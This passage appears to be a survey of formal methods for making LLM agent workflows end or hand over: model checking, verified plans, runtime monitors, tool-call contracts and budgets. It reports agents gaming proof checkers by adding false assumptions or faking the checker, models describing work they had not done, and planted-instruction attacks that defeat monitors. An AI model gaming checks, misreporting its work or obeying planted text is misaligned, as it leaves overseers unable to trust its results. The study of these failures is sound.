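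The researchers tested the program on 18 workflows they had written to include typical mistakes. It found structural defects in five, including an email assistant that drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no step for sending them. Ten workflows had no human step, although some arguably did not need one. These results show that the program can find planted faults, but they don't measure how common such faults are. For one framework, the program recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a step called "manager approval" as a model call.

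*Agentproof* also offers a small language for rules about order, but its notation can mislead. The rule "deploy -> F approve" looks like a response property, but the program reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval passes. Similarly, "escalate -> F accepted" would miss a refund request that the agent escalates once and nobody ever accepts. A version with a maximum number of steps would catch it, provided the run lasts long enough.

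### Agents that wait for one another

Deadlock is a greater danger when several agents share records and exchange messages. In the tool by Xia and colleagues, a language model first lists the agents, their locks and their message channels, then writes the steps each agent should follow. The tool translates these steps into TLA+, a language for specifying systems whose parts run at the same time. A model checker called TLC tries every order of steps, allowing at most a few messages to wait in each channel. If it finds a deadlock, it returns the steps that lead to it, and the language model uses them to repair the plan.

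Xia and colleagues tested this on plans that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 48 tasks at three difficulty levels. Thirty plans passed on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only four of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after at most four repairs each. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. The nine tasks that involved only locks needed no repair, presumably because the model had learned the standard remedy of taking locks in a fixed order. The difficult cases combined messages with retries or branches.

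Five repairs followed a different problem, a TLC timeout. In these repairs, the language model sometimes simplified the plan's retries and branches, so the verified version no longer covered everything the task required. Simplifying the retries is a concern when checking for endless work, because they create the plan's cycles.

They then ran the tasks with smaller models and compared several ways of using the plans. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per row.

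| How the agents coordinated | Met every objective | Ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| verified plan, with a monitor rejecting undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| verified plan in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a mediator performing all coordination | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| shared chat room, no plan | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest stuck runs but met every objective in less than half of its runs, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Verified plans could still get stuck because agents did not always follow the order of steps that TLC had checked. Xia and colleagues left liveness out of the TLC checks to allow a reviewer to keep rejecting drafts.

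*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes another approach, which avoids the search for deadlocks. A developer writes one global workflow, and the paper's software derives a separate program for each agent from it. The workflow names a sender and a receiver for every message, so no agent waits for a message that nobody was meant to send.

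Branches complicate this. In one example, a planner decides whether its plan needs review, and an orchestrator combines any review with the result of carrying out the plan. If the orchestrator does not receive the planner's decision, it cannot determine whether to wait for a review. Every branch and loop in the language therefore has an owner, and in the derived programs the owner sends its decision to the other agents. Multiparty session types, an older method, also derive local descriptions from a global one, but they usually reject a workflow if agents that take no part in a choice would behave inconsistently between branches. The owner's messages make that restriction unnecessary. Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs cannot deadlock, and the proof assistant Lean has checked their proofs.

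The guarantee covers the exchange of messages, but not what happens inside model calls, tool calls and human actions. If the human reviewer in the example never replies, the orchestrator waits forever. A loop can also run forever without any deadlock. In another of the paper's examples, one agent tosses a coin and both agents do another round each time it lands heads. A workflow therefore still needs timeouts and limits on rounds, even if its messages always match.

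### Plans that cannot loop

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to guaranteeing that work ends. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks it. The plan consists of states joined by transitions, each of which performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must be true for the transition to occur. The plan ends in an "accepting" state if the task succeeded and in a "halting" state if it cannot safely continue.

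One plan cancels a flight reservation. It looks up the booking, calculates how many hours ago the customer made it, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less. Otherwise it halts. For each state $s$, the verifier works out a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes everything known about the data at that point, such as what the lookup returned. It then makes two progress checks on every state that is not an ending:

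- **Reachability:** $\Sigma(s)$ must be satisfiable. If it is not, the state belongs to a branch that can never run.
- **Guard feasibility:** $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n)$, where $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the guards on the ways out. Whatever the data, at least one way out must be open.

The guards "hours ≤ 24" and "hours > 24" pass the second check. If the model had written "hours < 24" and "hours > 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would get stuck, and the verifier would reject the plan.

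Neither check excludes endless work. The cycle between *working* and *waiting* would pass both, since each state is reachable and has a way out. The verifier excludes it with a separate rule that rejects every plan containing a cycle. He and colleagues explain that they need this rule because their encoding has to process the states in order. The rule also ensures that runs end, provided that every call returns and the tools behave as specified. A run that follows a verified plan can always take another step until it reaches an ending, and it can never visit a state twice, so it must end within as many steps as the plan has states. Plans can still repeat an action for each item on a list.

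A plan can reach an ending without handing the task to a person. In one sample plan, a rejected cancellation leads to a halting state named "escalate", but no step in the plan contacts anyone, so the harness would have to put the case in a queue.

The run can also last longer than the plan. If a tool call fails, for instance from a network timeout, the agent stays in the same state and retries, and He and colleagues state no limit on retries. In the usual mode, the agent may also depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. If no plan passes every check within the allowed attempts, the system uses the best partly verified one. The test runs had a 100-step cap, and an operator would need a similar one.

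The ban on cycles also makes required follow-up actions easy to check. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Because every path through the plan ends, "eventually" means "before the end", and the verifier can check at each ending whether the required actions have occurred. During the run, a monitor blocks calls that would break a rule, but it cannot block an omission. It checks for missing follow-ups only when the task is complete, so it cannot catch them if the task never completes.

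He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. The Toolathlon tasks they chose involve files, documents and the command line. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell shows the best result among four alternatives, then the result with the plan and the monitor.

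| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

The best Toolathlon result with enforcement was 19%, or eight of 43 tasks. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks but broke a rule in eight of them. Enforcement thus raised the number of tasks completed without breaking a rule from five to eight, but lowered the total completed from 13 to eight. Guaranteeing that a plan will end is of limited use if the agent can't complete the task.

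The system broke no rules in any of the tests, which is expected because the monitor enforces the same rules the evaluation uses. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

Checking plans in advance appears to help only slightly. On the airline tasks, adding verification to an unverified plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's success from 44% to 46%, a difference of one task, and left Gemini's at 32%. Building plans from reusable, already verified parts raised success to 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and 38% for Gemini, and adding the monitor raised it to 60% and 62%. In five further airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, the full system averaged 51% and the best of three alternatives averaged 48%, a difference well within the uncertainty.

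Plans may have a clearer benefit for handoffs. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a plan often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the change. It transferred customers in 23 of the tasks that required a change. With a plan that named the next action, it always made a change.

### Liveness proofs written by models

A proof can cover any number of requests and any retry limit, which a model checker's search through individual states usually can't. Such proofs used to take experts a long time, but language models can now write some of them, and a proof checker can verify the result.

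*TLAPS-Bench* includes a short proof about FLASH, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent between processors. The proof shows that a pending message is eventually delivered. The same argument works for the refund desk's timeout, where the claim is G (waiting → F working):

1. While a request is in *waiting*, the timeout step is possible.
2. If the harness takes that step, the request moves to *working*.
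3. The only other way out of *waiting* is a reply from the tool, which also leads to *working*.
4. The harness is weakly fair, so it cannot leave the timeout step possible forever without taking it.

The request therefore returns to *working*. A proof that the whole task ends combines steps like this one with a decreasing measure, for example the number of tool calls left.

The benchmark currently has 70 properties, nine of them liveness properties, from 12 specifications. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Both proved all eight liveness properties of FLASH, even at low reasoning effort. No model proved the ninth, which is that no process starves in a protocol for updating processors' memory tables. GPT-6.1 Sol proved only 23 of the other 61 properties, so liveness was not the main obstacle. But the FLASH proofs all follow the pattern above or chain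 several such steps together, so they are weak evidence of how the models would handle harder arguments.

Some agents also tried to cheat. One added a false assumption that let it prove anything, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark therefore restricts what agents may edit and checks each finished proof in a fresh environment.

Strelbytska and colleagues found liveness properties harder to prove in their larger collection of translated specifications. Their agents proved 304 of 809 liveness properties (38%), compared with 65% of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. Some of the unproved properties are false, so the percentages understate the agents' ability. In a separate test with 40 properties known to be provable, eleven models succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness tasks and in 73 to 76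 of 110 attempts at each other type of task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks. The best models can therefore write the proofs for properties of this difficulty, and the harder problem is knowing whether the property is true and the specification is right.

One of their cases shows how a correct proof can hide a useless design. The specification described how a group of computers elects a leader, and the property to check was that no two computers lead at the same time. One agent argued that the property was false, but a second agent found that the first's counterexample began with an impossible step. The first agent then proved the property, which held because an error in the specification prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate. The specification also included the liveness property that a leader eventually emerges, which every run with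 three or more computers violates.

Even if the specification is right, a proof about it covers the refund desk only if the harness behaves as specified. Strelbytska and colleagues leave the link between specifications and working code to future work. Step 1 of the timeout proof is easy to get wrong. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness at first checked time limits only between attempts, so it could not take the timeout step during an attempt, and the proof would not have applied.

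## Monitoring and enforcing the promise during a run

The running harness may differ from the design that was checked, so operators also monitor the runs. Suppose a customer asked for a refund an hour ago and has heard nothing. Under the promise G (request → F answer), every request must eventually get an answer, which is any message that tells the customer the outcome. The monitor cannot report a violation, because the answer may still come. But it should report this case differently from a request the shop settled yesterday.

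Temporal logic on finite runs evaluates formulas on a log that ends. F p means p holds at some point in the log, and G p means p holds at every point. X p means there is a next event and p holds there. Every formula is therefore either true or false of the current log. The monitor also works out whether later events could change the result, which gives four verdicts: true so far, permanently true, false so far and permanently false.

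| | No later event can change this | Later events could change this |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is true of the log | settled true | true so far |
| The formula is false of the log | settled false | false so far |

The next table follows three formulas through a log of five events.

| Event | G (request → F answer) | F answer | G (payments ≤ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer requests a refund | false so far | false so far | true so far |
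| 2. The agent looks up the order | false so far | false so far | true so far |
| 3. The shop pays | false so far | false so far | true so far |
| 4. The agent tells the customer | true so far | settled true | true so far |
| 5. The shop pays again by mistake | true so far | settled true | settled false |

The verdict on the promise in the first column is never final, because an answer can always make it true so far and a new request from the customer can make it false so far again. "False so far" means that an obligation is open, so an operator can list every request with that verdict. The list does not show which requests are hopeless, because the verdict is the same after an hour and after three days. With a deadline, the verdict would become permanently false once a request missed it.

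Each verdict becomes final once the log is complete, so the operator has to choose carefully where the log ends. If it ends when the agent puts the case in the staff queue, the monitor records a failure even if an employee answers the next morning. If the session never ends, the monitor never records a failure. For the refund desk, the log should follow the request until it is settled or its deadline passes, even after the agent's chat ends.

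### Contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which applies these verdicts to an agent's tool calls. The operator writes contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. On the refund desk, the assumption might be that the payment service answers every call, and the guarantee that every request gets an answer.

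The formulas use yes-or-no tests that ordinary code can perform, such as whether the agent called the refund tool or how many calls it has made. ContrAgent translates each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. The automaton for G (request → F answer) needs only two states, *nothing owed* and *answer owed*. A request moves it to *answer owed*, and an answer moves it back. A complete log satisfies the promise if the automaton ends in *nothing owed*.

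Before a tool call runs, ContrAgent simulates it on the automata. If the call would make a guarantee impossible to satisfy, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects the agent to a safe alternative or escalates to a person, depending on the contract. It can never block a call because of G (request → F answer), since the automaton can always return from *answer owed* to *nothing owed*. Instead, ContrAgent reminds the agent of every open obligation when the session is about to end. If the answer is still missing at the end, the contract fails.

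We may also have to wait until then to assign blame. If the payment service has not replied and the customer has no answer, both the assumption and the guarantee are false so far. If the service never replies, the assumption is false for the complete log, so under the contract the agent is not at fault for the missing answer.

Xiao and colleagues prove that checking during the run and checking afterwards give the same result for safety properties, provided that the assumption holds on the complete log. If the complete log violates a safety guarantee, there was a point in the run after which no later event could prevent the violation, so the live monitor reported a failure there. Conversely, no later event can undo a failure that the live monitor has reported, so the complete log violates the guarantee too. The first half of this argument does not work for G (request → F answer), because an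 answer could still have come after any point in a log that lacks one.

Finite logs also change which properties count as safety properties. One example is the rule that the agent's next action after a refund must be a confirmation. On infinite runs, this is a safety property, because any other next action violates it. But a finite run may end right after the refund. That log violates the rule even though a confirmation could still have followed, so the proposition does not cover this case. The rule therefore also needs a check at the end of the session.

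The main live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedure permitted some tasks but not others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

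ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, about a tenth of what the second model added. With a weaker agent, it still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%.

The other three tests used recorded runs. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in text that the agent reads, the contracts would have cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. The contracts depended on information about each task's legitimate recipients, which a real shop may not have. On R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records, ContrAgent scored 91.8% and GPT-4o scored 74.4% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

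The τ²-bench results depended heavily on the choice of rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four tries, depending on the domain, but it completed none in all four without breaking a rule. Most violations were of one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed in all four tries with no violations rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. None of the four tests isolates the effect of the end-of-session reminders, so they are better evidence about prohibitions and required order than about requirements that something eventually happens.

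### What the log has to contain

A monitor can use only what the log records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo's recorded runs through an established monitor with five general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs, including 79.2% of those in the banking tasks.

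The recordings were the main cause. They contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment, and no times, so nobody could use them to check a 48-hour deadline. A refund desk should log at least the time of each event, the request it belongs to, and every acceptance by an employee.

The log's contents must also come from the right source. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allowed payments only to recipients who appeared in earlier records. An attacker who planted one line in those records defeated the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the recipient to come from the specific lookup that should supply it stopped this attack. Similarly, the refund desk should log an answer when the mail system sends it, not when the agent reports writing it.

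When events occur on several machines, the monitor may also lack the latest ones. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which one agent merges a code change after seeing that it passed its tests, while a message about a later failure is still on its way. Bollig's monitor evaluates each condition only on events that could already have influenced the agent making the decision, so the decision can still turn out to be wrong. A proof checked in the proof assistant Lean shows that the monitor performs this evaluation correctly.

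An employee at the refund desk might accept a case just before the deadline. If the acceptance hasn't reached the harness yet, the harness might still send the customer a message saying that nobody has decided. The shop can avoid such contradictions by having one database record either the acceptance or the fallback, whichever arrives first.

### What blocking cannot do

Xiao and colleagues build on work from 2000 by Schneider, a co-author of *Defining Liveness*. His monitors enforce safety properties by halting a run at the first forbidden action. Halting cannot enforce G (request → F answer), because if the harness halts a run while a customer is waiting, the log ends without an answer and the verdict changes from "false so far" to false.

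Blocking an action does not make the model choose a better one. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent lowered the success rate from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after being told that a call was blocked, although it could have.

A harness can still move an open request towards an outcome by keeping the session open, reminding the agent what is missing, or handing the case to a person itself. Keeping the session open may only produce a livelock, in which the model repeatedly reports that it has finished and the harness repeatedly returns it to the task. A reminder works only if the model acts on it. Of the three, only the handoff does not depend on what the model does next.

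Existing tools mostly don't enforce this promise. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call with a logic solver and prompts the model for another if the call would break a rule. On *τ-bench*, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100% and its task success from 71.8% to 75.2%.

Agent-C's rules can also require later actions, such as closing every file the agent opens. When the model writes a closing message, the solver checks whether the rules allow the run to end there. If a required call may be missing, Agent-C ends the session with an error label, which is useful to the harness but does not close the file.

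In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) don't enforce "eventually" requirements during a run, but score them after it ends. For the other rules, they compared two responses to violations, testing them on seven models. "Block-and-warn" stops the call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

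Block-and-warn raised five models' average compliance scores, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 0.596 to 0.867. Soft-block instead lowered that model's score to 0.530, because a run cannot recover once it has ended. According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but its table shows this for only three. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping in the middle of an irreversible procedure can cause harm. For example, a refund agent stopped after making the payment but before messaging the customer would leave the customer uninformed.

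They also used the compliance score as a reward to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Training can make the model more likely to choose the right action, which blocking alone cannot do, but it does not guarantee that choice.

In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), the developer describes the agent's work as a set of states, and the model sees only the tools allowed in the current state. The software checks in advance that every state has some path to a final one. This property, written AG EF final, does not guarantee that a run ever reaches a final state.

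Sikaroudi tested this on the 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*, with simulated customers who at first refused to confirm changes and told the agent to "just do it". An ordinary agent made changes without a clear "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never did, but this had to be the result because the test for violations was the same as the test that unlocked the tools.

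With Haiku, the Concordat agent succeeded in 105 of the 128 runs, compared with 112 for the ordinary agent. In 11 of the 13 runs where only the ordinary agent succeeded, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals. These 11 runs would satisfy "finish or hand over", even though the agent only needed to ask again.

Sikaroudi then added an instruction saying that a refusal to confirm is not a reason to transfer a customer. In the next test, which used GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the ordinary agent transferred 11. Because the model had also changed, the test cannot show how much the instruction helped.

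| System | When the agent attempts a forbidden action | When the model stops with an obligation open |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | blocks, redirects or escalates | reminds the agent, then records a failure |
| Agent-C | asks the model for another call | ends the session with an error label |
| AgentLTL | blocks with a warning, or ends the run after three violations | lowers the score afterwards |
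| Concordat | has already withheld the tool | ends the run with a status such as "waiting" |

For the refund desk, the harness could combine a reminder with its own handoff:

1. When the model writes a closing message, the harness reads the monitor's verdict on the request.
2. If the verdict is "false so far", the harness keeps the session open and tells the agent what is missing.
3. After two reminders, or when the agent's time runs out, the harness stops calling the model and puts the case in the staff queue.
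4. If no employee has accepted the case by the deadline, the harness tells the customer that the shop has not reached a decision.

The last two steps are ordinary code, so a model checker can verify them before launch. The monitor then mainly has to detect when the running harness fails to carry them out.

### The cost of strict checking

LoopSkill (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a control system for coding agents, goes further than these tools by requiring exact evidence for every change in a task's official status. A single component keeps the official record and accepts a report only if the task, the code version and several other identifiers match it. A reviewer must then examine exactly the same code. Formal completion also requires confirmation that the timer that starts new work has been paused.

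Zhao and colleagues compared LoopSkill with two simpler setups on 20 software repair tasks. They gave each run 30 minutes, including any time spent on reports and reviews, and then checked the code with hidden tests.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| coding agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| full LoopSkill control | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 runs under full control reached formal completion, although seven of them had produced correct code. Two other runs do not count because the agents had been exposed to earlier solutions or private material.

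The study is exploratory, and Zhao and colleagues cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing interim results. Among the 18 tasks with valid results for both set-ups, the agent with a reviewer solved four that full control did not, and there were no tasks that only full control solved. A difference this small could be chance (p = 0.125). Zero completions in 19 runs is much harder to attribute to chance, but that result applies only to this version of the software and this time limit.

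Most of the runs failed because of reporting or registration errors. In eight, the report did not meet the system's requirements, for example because it identified the code with the wrong kind of fingerprint. Six failed while registering the task or its identifiers, three while recovering after it was unclear whether a message had been delivered, and two because the agent broke a rule at the start.

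Zhao and colleagues conclude that they left too much of the protocol to the language model, which had to copy identifiers, choose between several fingerprints and fill in strict forms. They want to keep the checks but have ordinary software produce these values, so that the model only has to interpret the problem and write the code. Their study shows the problems strict checking caused, but they did not measure how many false reports it stopped.

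ContrAgent's much lower cost is consistent with this explanation, since it reads the tool calls the agent already makes and requires no extra forms. On a refund desk, the harness should likewise fill in the request number, the payment key and the time of each event, while the model decides whether the customer is entitled to a refund.

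## Where formal guarantees fall short of open-ended work

Suppose the shop has proved that every refund request is eventually completed or accepted by staff, assuming that employees eventually take any case that stays in the queue. Once a month, an old maintenance script deletes cases more than 30 days old. The design used for model checking did not include this script, so the proof does not cover requests that are deleted before an employee takes them. Those customers wait forever, even though the proof is still correct about the design.

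Real systems take many steps like this. A developer may restore yesterday's database, which returns an accepted case to *received*, or an employee may merge two requests and close the wrong one. Nobody can list all such steps in advance, but a monitor can report any state change that isn't in the design, which would at least expose the first deletion.

The mismatch can also lie inside the harness. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that an agent's workspace includes everything the agent can change, but one agent program saved its work outside the directory that the gate reads and reported success. They nearly published this as an example of an agent that never gets its task right.

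Their limit on attempts without progress had a different fault. Six components of the harness compared the agent's files with a snapshot from the start of the run, so once one attempt had changed something, every later attempt seemed to make progress. An agent that then did nothing could continue until it reached the cap on total attempts.

In another of their errors, the code allowed the time reserved for a handoff note to be exactly half the total limit, although one result requires it to be less than half. The test for this boundary passed because its author had based it on the code rather than the inequality. A reviewer found the error by checking the inequality for many different limits. In the same way, operators can test every assumption about the harness that a proof relies on, and repeat the tests whenever the code changes.

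### Work without an agreed test of success

A refund is done when the payment service has recorded the payment, but there is no such record for a task like "Find out why customers return so many shoes". The shop could define *done* as "a report exists", which is easy to prove but useless. It could use a checklist, but a report can meet every item and still miss the reason. Or it could require the manager to be satisfied, but then *done* depends on a person, and the harness cannot make it happen.

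Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems, according to Inc. Russia. The models produced 135 papers, one for each model and problem, so a guarantee that every task ends with a paper would have held. None of the papers met all the conditions set by the problems' authors. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, in most cases because the model described work it had not done. In 21 cases the model narrowed the task without saying so, which made *done* easier to reach, and checking a formula about *done* cannot reveal that change.

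These verdicts need some caution because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also ranked first among the models tested. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with those on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. If a gate relied on this judge, its verdicts on quality would therefore often differ from those of the people it replaced. More working time did not help either. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 1.3 hours.

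### Duties that never end

An agent told to "watch this server" should never finish. The usual requirement for such a task is G F checkpoint, which means that the agent reaches a useful checkpoint again and again, without end. A checkpoint might be a record that the agent has read and assessed the server's logs.

This formula rules out an agent that eventually stops checking, but little else. An agent that waits one hour before its first check and doubles the wait after each check satisfies the formula, but after its tenth check it waits 1,024 hours, or about six weeks. A log also cannot show whether an agent satisfies the formula, because after the log ends the agent could keep checking forever or never check again.

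A deadline fixes both problems. The formula G F≤15min checkpoint requires a check at least every 15 minutes. But the agent can check on time and still overlook a fault, so the operator also needs G (fault → F≤5min alert). The harness cannot test this second formula directly, because a fault on the server may not appear in the log. The operator can instead cause harmless faults on purpose and count the alerts. The operator must also limit false alarms, because an agent that sends an alert every five minutes would satisfy the second formula too.

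Standing duties also conflict with budgets, because a cap on attempts eventually ends the monitoring. Dividing the duty into shifts resolves this. Every 15 minutes, ordinary code starts a new run with its own limits, and the run must end in a checkpoint or a handoff to the engineer on call. If every shift ends and the scheduler keeps starting new ones, checkpoints or handoffs continue for as long as the duty lasts. The agent can still miss problems that develop across shifts. A disk that fills by 1% a day looks normal to an agent that compares each reading only with the last one, so the harness has to keep older readings.

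OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents succeed unaided in 79% of the tasks its researchers give them in monitoring training runs. That rate is high for a single task, but failures add up when an agent has a standing duty. If an agent had a 0.79 probability of success each day, independently of other days, its chance of going a week without a failure would be $0.79^7$, or about 19%. This calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI counts tasks, not days.

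### Tasks that keep growing

Suppose the shop asks an agent to improve its help pages. The agent takes the oldest open sub-task, decides it is too large and splits it into two. If it does this every time, after $n$ steps it has $n+1$ open sub-tasks and has completed none.

An agent that splits every sub-task into more sub-tasks is never idle, and it eventually reaches each one. If the designer counts a split as an ending, every sub-task ends even though the task never does. Allegrini and colleagues avoid this case by having the host turn a request into a finite graph of sub-tasks. Their rule that the host replies only after invoking every sub-task works for such a graph, but if the graph keeps growing, the host may never be able to reply.

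Real agents split some sub-tasks and complete others. Suppose an agent splits each sub-task with probability $p$ and otherwise completes it, independently of the rest. The probability $q$ that the whole task ever finishes then satisfies

$$q = (1-p) + p\,q^2,$$

because after a split both halves have to finish. The relevant solution is $q = 1$ if $p$ is at most one half, and $q = (1-p)/p$ if it is larger. Below one half, the average number of sub-tasks is $1/(1-2p)$.

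| Chance of a split | Chance that the task ever finishes | Average number of sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 5 |
| 49% | 100% | 50 |
| 50% | 100% | infinite |
| 60% | 67% | infinite |

A slightly greater tendency to split can therefore turn a manageable task into an endless one. An operator is unlikely to know $p$ well enough to rely on it, and $p$ may change during the run.

A limit on the depth of splitting guarantees that the task ends, whatever the agent chooses. The original task has level $d$, each half has one level less than its parent, and a sub-task at level 0 cannot be split. The proof uses a decreasing measure, which is the sum of $2^{k+1}-1$ over all open sub-tasks, where $k$ is the level of each sub-task.

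- A split replaces $2^{k+1}-1$ with two sub-tasks that count $2^k-1$ each. Together they count $2^{k+1}-2$, so the total falls by one.
- Completing a sub-task removes its whole number, which is at least one.

With $d = 3$, the total starts at 15, so the agent can take at most 15 steps (seven splits and eight completions). With $d = 10$, the maximum is 2,047. If the agent may split a sub-task into any finite number of parts, the depth limit still guarantees that the process ends, but nobody can calculate the maximum in advance.

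The harness can instead allow $S$ two-way splits for the whole task, which gives at most $2S+1$ steps. This budget has to be global because if each new sub-task could be split once, the splitting could go on forever, just as repairs could when each one restored the repair budget. Both limits also assume that each step returns and that the harness hands over any sub-task the agent can neither complete nor split.

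Tight limits stop useful work too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. A cap of 100 subagents would have prevented that. But this is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such large jobs finish.

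### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code, then loops if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this agent, so it cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

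Neither theorem rules out proofs about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that a loop stops if a counter ends it after ten rounds. A checker can also give correct answers about many programs if it is allowed to answer "don't know" about the rest.

The theorem does matter when agents write and run their own scripts. A script that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it stops means settling the conjecture. But the harness can stop every script after ten minutes without predicting anything. The guarantee "the script ends or the harness stops it" therefore holds for all scripts, including those nobody can analyse.

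*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Turing's theorem alone does not imply this, because it rules out only a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A powerful program may still be easy to predict in one respect, such as whether it stops when its time runs out.

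### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw the opposite lesson. They argue that developers should build AI systems to halt from the start:

1. No program can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether its outputs will always satisfy a given "judge function", a program that approves or rejects each output.
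2. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, a program could in principle test all $2^L$ inputs.
3. An agent runs such a network in a loop, and the loop may wait for an output that never comes.
4. A step counter restores the guarantee, as does a built-in parameter that eventually forces the model into a final state.
5. Once a system always halts, other properties become decidable, including whether it satisfies the judge function.

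The first four steps are sound, and the counter in the fourth limits how many times the loop runs. The fifth step also needs a limit on the size of the input. Even if a program halts on every whole number, no general method can decide whether it ever outputs 1, because there are infinitely many numbers to try. An agent's input is limited if the harness caps both the number of tool calls and the length of each result.

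A decidable property can still be infeasible to check in practice. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limits on the order of $2^{80}$ instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but at a billion checks per second, $2^{80}$ checks would still take about 38 million years. They also make a more practical suggestion, which is to run the judge function on each output as it appears and replace rejected outputs with a harmless default. This works for any system that halts, but it requires a good judge function, and the default may be of little use to the customer.

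They also propose giving the AI system a reason to stop, by subtracting a growing cost of time from its reward:

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t).$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a time cost that eventually exceeds every possible reward. If the largest reward is 100 and the cost after $t$ minutes is $e^{0.1t}$, $U$ is negative after about 46 minutes. This has been described as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it holds only if the system maximises $U$. A model trained on such a reward may learn to finish sooner and still not be certain to finish, whereas a counter in the harness works regardless of what the model has learned.

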